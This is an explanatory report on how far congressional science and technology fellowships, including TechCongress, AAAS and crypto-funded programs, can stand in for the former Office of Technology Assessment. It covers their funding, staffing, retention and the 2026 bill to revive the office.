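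CoinDesk's *From bitcoin mining to the Hill* (2026) described the first two fellows in May. Jacob Smagula, who graduated from college in 2026, had worked in government relations for a bitcoin mining company and was on the policy team of the DeFi Education Fund. He was to join Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Hugo Swangstu, a 2025 graduate who had interned for Torres and another House Democrat, was to join Representative Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat.

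The defenses of the AAAS cohort mostly fail for the American Innovation Project's fellows. AAAS is a scientific society that got about a third of its cohort's money from companies with a stake in AI law. The American Innovation Project is an advocacy group, and most of its known backers are crypto businesses or groups that promote crypto. Mundie had argued that Congress should hear from people who build the technology, but Smagula's experience was in policy and government relations. These fellows had at least worked in Congress before, which many of AAAS's scientists had not. Their offices can still say that the member decides, but a member who relies on a recent graduate for advice about crypto has little way of knowing what the graduate's training left out.

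The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) started a similar program the same month, according to *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows*. In Bitcoin Magazine's *BPI's Congressional Fellowship Program*, the institute promised offices "real-time expertise on Bitcoin-related legislation."

CoinDesk reported that some of the American Innovation Project's first money came from the Cedar Innovation Foundation, whose funders are anonymous. If any of that money went toward the fellowship, those funders are the kind of original source that Moore wanted the House to make public.

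## Which parts of the Office's work fellows can do

Few supporters of fellowships say that fellows can replace OTA. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that OTA's closure was a major cause of the shortage of technical expertise that TechCongress tries to ease. Graves valued the programs as a stopgap but thought Congress's reliance on fellows was "suboptimal." Kohn, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called fellowships "a good start," but was comparing them with lobbyists who were offering Congress their own draft AI bills.

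Kohn's colleague Erica Goldman, also writing for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a test that helps show which parts of OTA's work fellows can do. David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard found that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient (relevant to the decision at hand), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a process that people on all sides consider fair). They also found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others. Goldman thinks OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Fellows have nearly the opposite strengths.

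### Inside the office that writes the bill

Congressional offices often need an answer the same day. One of the ten fellows David Shorr interviewed for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* frequently found information for colleagues on deadline, and a supervisor said that having a fellow "just made us so much faster." GAO and CRS can also answer quickly, but someone has to know what to ask them. A fellow can notice things that nobody has asked about. One fellow Shorr interviewed noticed in their first month that an agency had not updated its privacy protections as the law required.

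Fellows can also help write legislation. OTA set out options and let Congress choose among them, which helped it keep the trust of both parties, but someone else had to turn its findings into a bill. The American Physical Society's APS News (2026) describes how one fellow, Nesselrodt, helped write amendments to the annual defense bill. One dealt with the risks of integrating AI with nuclear weapons systems and led to a Defense Department report to Congress. Another called for a study on reusing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

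With both amendments, Nesselrodt helped get someone else to study the question. One of Shorr's fellows worked mainly this way, commissioning many studies from bodies such as GAO and CRS. TechCongress takes new fellows on a tour of CRS because they will deal with it regularly. Fellows can help an office ask a good question and use the answer, but people with more time still need to do the research.

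In a short piece for New America, Moore credited fellows with writing the technology provisions of the COVID relief packages and with getting a bill signed into law to strengthen the national stockpile of medical supplies. These are a founder's claims about his own program. OTA was never meant to draft bills or help pass them.

### Long studies and the trust of both parties

A full OTA study could take longer than a fellow's term. Fellows also have no advisory panel to argue over their work and no outside reviewers to check it, even though they often get questions outside their field. For such questions, OTA could hire a contractor who knew the subject. One fellow told Shorr that clashing with two other fellows over an issue in his own specialty had made him more careful with subjects he knew less well.

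A fellow's writing for a congressional office usually stays in that office. OTA's reports are still available in archives at the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, where anyone can read and criticize them. Congress now gets much of its published analysis from think tanks. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) traced the policy documents that government bodies cite and found that think tanks produced close to 58% of those Congress cited that drew on science, a higher share than for other federal bodies. Many think tanks have their own positions to defend. A fellow can warn one member that a report is slanted, but cannot provide a neutral report to all 535 members.

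Bipartisan control is the part of the Office's work that fellows replace least well. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that support agencies' staff have to be nonpartisan, unlike committee and personal staff, and that congressional aides of all political views trust them. A fellow joins one side's staff. TechCongress tries to split its classes evenly between the parties, and Moore told the House in 2021 that fellows train together and often go on to work across party lines. The even split gives both parties technical advisers, and the cross-party work probably helps with individual bills, but neither gives a divided committee a report that both sides accept and can cite.

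### Fifteen fellows and 535 members

OTA worked mainly for committees, so it did not serve every office equally. Fellows serve even fewer offices. TechCongress has fifteen fellows in 2026, or one for every 36 voting members of Congress. AAAS's 2025–26 class adds 38 congressional fellows, bringing the total to 53, or about one for every ten members. Horizon and smaller programs add more, but most offices still have no technical fellow. Moore suggested in 2021 that Congress could treat fellows as a shared resource, and he wanted his proposed register to list their expertise so that other offices could find them.

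TechCongress has placed roughly 140 people. If each had worked a full year, they would have given Congress about as much time in total as OTA's permanent staff did in a single year. The actual total is lower because orientation and interviews take up part of the term. AAAS fellows add a good deal more time, but Congress already had AAAS fellows while OTA was open, so these cannot all count as making up for its closure.

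Fellows also cost much less than OTA did. Stipends for 53 fellows would come to about $4.8 million a year at the $91,000 that AIP pays, before benefits and the expense of running the programs. That is around a tenth of OTA's final budget in today's money, and Congress pays little or none of it.

Lobbyists heavily outnumber the fellows who are supposed to check their claims. Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is more than 350 lobbyists, or over twenty for each TechCongress fellow.

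### Fellows who leave and Congress's reluctance to hire

Kevin Kosar's main criticism is that fellows usually leave within a year or two, which makes it almost impossible for Congress to build up its own expertise. OTA also brought in temporary contractors and panelists for its studies, but it had about 140 permanent staff who could remember what earlier studies had found and which outside experts had been reliable. When a fellow leaves, the next one starts again with orientation. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, calls the fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress," and an office that hosts a new fellow each year has to teach each one from the beginning.

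Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows wanted to remain in Congress and just under a third were able to. In December 2025, TechCongress counted 35 former fellows working as congressional staff, out of 130 it had placed. Five of the 35 were from that year's class. One of them, Ilona Bodnar, became a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and another, Rahul Hebbar, went to work on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

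Those 35 people are a real gain. By Moore's 2021 estimate, TechCongress's alumni alone may now outnumber all the technologists who worked in Congress then, but they would still make up only about 1% of its legislative staff. TechCongress says in a job advertisement that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. Many of them must therefore work outside Congress, where they may do useful work but are no longer nearby when a committee has a question.

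Kosar also asks why Congress does not hire its own experts. Supporters of fellowships mostly accept his point. Graves told Bordelon that fellowships are the least bad option if Congress will not pay for permanent staff. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had one of the first AAAS AI fellows, said more money for staff "would reduce the need for fellowships." Kosar sees fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government.

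The obstacle is mostly political. Kosar told Transformer that paying for Congress takes a tiny share of federal spending, but that voters often assume it already has too many staff, so few politicians argue for more. Congress cut its support agencies as well as its committees. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*, GAO and CRS lost about a third of their employees between 1994 and 2015.

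### What Congress could pay for itself

Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that Representative Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI during the next Congress, which runs for two years from January 2027. Although called a fellow, the recruit will join his personal staff directly instead of coming through an outside program. No other House member appears to have such a post. In most offices, an aide covers AI along with several other subjects.

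Moran has introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but he does not sit on the committees most relevant to major AI legislation, so he cannot count on their staff. Many members are in the same position. The new post in his office is the kind of hiring Kosar wants, but it serves only that office and depends on Moran staying interested and winning reelection.

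Lenhart wants Congress to rebuild committee staff. A 1946 law let each standing committee hire subject experts based on "fitness" and without regard to party, and a 1970 law reserved some of those jobs for the minority party. House committees now have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart argues that without enough experts, an investigation produces only a letter, a press release and a hearing designed for social media.

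Shorr's fellows also mentioned letters and hearings more often than any other kind of work. A technologist can improve both, but an investigation like the sixteen-month antitrust one requires a committee's permanent staff. Lenhart's other example is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which committee staff drafted in 2022 but which never became law.

A change in party control can push experts out of committee jobs, just as the end of a fellowship does, because the majority party hires most of the staff. Democrats are due to take over the House in January 2027. Lenhart notes that Hakeem Jeffries, their likely Speaker, has promised that Congress will act as a check on the executive branch but has not included rebuilding congressional staff among his priorities.

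The most ambitious proposal would bring back OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. In the announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, says he can judge energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. This is a good argument for a shared office, since a single fellow would have the same difficulty.

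According to Will, the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* adds that the office would also carry out longer assessments and that both parties would help govern it. A 2019 version went further than the old OTA. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* explains that it would have let any member of Congress request an assessment and required the office to publish all its final assessments.

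The two-week deadline addresses OTA's old problem of delivering its work too late. The bill also borrows from the fellowships by letting the office's staff include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. They would leave as fellows do, but permanent colleagues could continue their work, and members of both parties could use it.

The bill will almost certainly die when this Congress ends in early January. Earlier versions never got past the House Administration Committee. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 52 sponsors, one of them a Republican. By LegiScan's count, the 2022 version had 32 sponsors and the 2023 version had 11, all Democrats. The new bill started with five. Its sponsors include Obernolte, who in June co-wrote a draft framework for regulating the most advanced AI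 models, so at least one Republican with a large role in AI policy wants the office back.

A Democratic House may not be enough to revive OTA. House Democrats, then in the majority, proposed $6 million for the office in fiscal 2020 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*), but it stayed closed. The new bill specifies no funding, and $6 million is still the most recent figure its supporters have requested.

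A new office with $6 million could support about nineteen people if it spent as much per permanent employee as OTA did, adjusted for inflation. That is only a few more people than TechCongress placed in 2026. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. Graves also thinks a new office would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

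### Whether fellowships make permanent jobs more likely

A free expert might help an office just enough that it stops asking for money to hire one, or might show the office why it needs one. TechCongress is counting on the second effect. Shorr says its theory is that good work by fellows will convince offices to create technology jobs. By 2018 that had happened twice, when Wyden hired Chris Soghoian and Senator Brian Schatz hired Sunmin Kim after their fellowships.

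The House Digital Service is the best evidence for TechCongress's theory. Fellows worked on its 2020 pilot, which tested a plan from two House leaders, Democrat Steny Hoyer and Republican Kevin McCarthy. A permanent service followed, which the House pays for itself. TechCongress calls it the first digital service in any US legislature. But the plan already had powerful supporters in both parties, and running the House's own technology is a different job from advising members on AI or nuclear weapons.

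The Defense Department's Technology and National Security Fellowship is weaker evidence. Moore says it was modeled on TechCongress and would bring its first full group of recent science and engineering graduates to Capitol Hill in fall 2021. It reduces Congress's dependence on private donors, but it supplies more temporary fellows rather than permanent experts. Senator Bartlett's 1963 complaint also applies in a mild form, since the Armed Services committees oversee the department that helps run the program.

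However, House committees had 85 fewer staff in 2023 than in 2015, the year TechCongress began, so the program's growth has not led to larger committees overall. But those totals do not show how many of the staff were technologists, and there is no clear example of an office deciding against hiring an expert because it could get a fellow for free.

Fellowships can hardly be the main reason OTA is still closed, because Congress had left it without money for twenty years before TechCongress placed anyone. Interest in permanent expertise has continued alongside the fellowships. GAO set up its larger technology team in 2019, and the House modernization committee, which hosted the 2020 digital fellows, had voted unanimously to recommend reviving OTA, according to The Fulcrum. The evidence suggests that fellowships have led to some individual jobs and helped create one House office, but have had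 little effect either way on the chances of a new OTA.

No independent study seems to have measured whether fellows change the laws Congress passes. Velez, a Virginia Tech researcher who helped map American programs that train scientists for policy work, reports "little extant data" on their impact. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarizes a study of how congressional staff and fellows use scientific information, but not whether fellows affect legislation. A useful test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one, and check which later hired a technologist with their own money.
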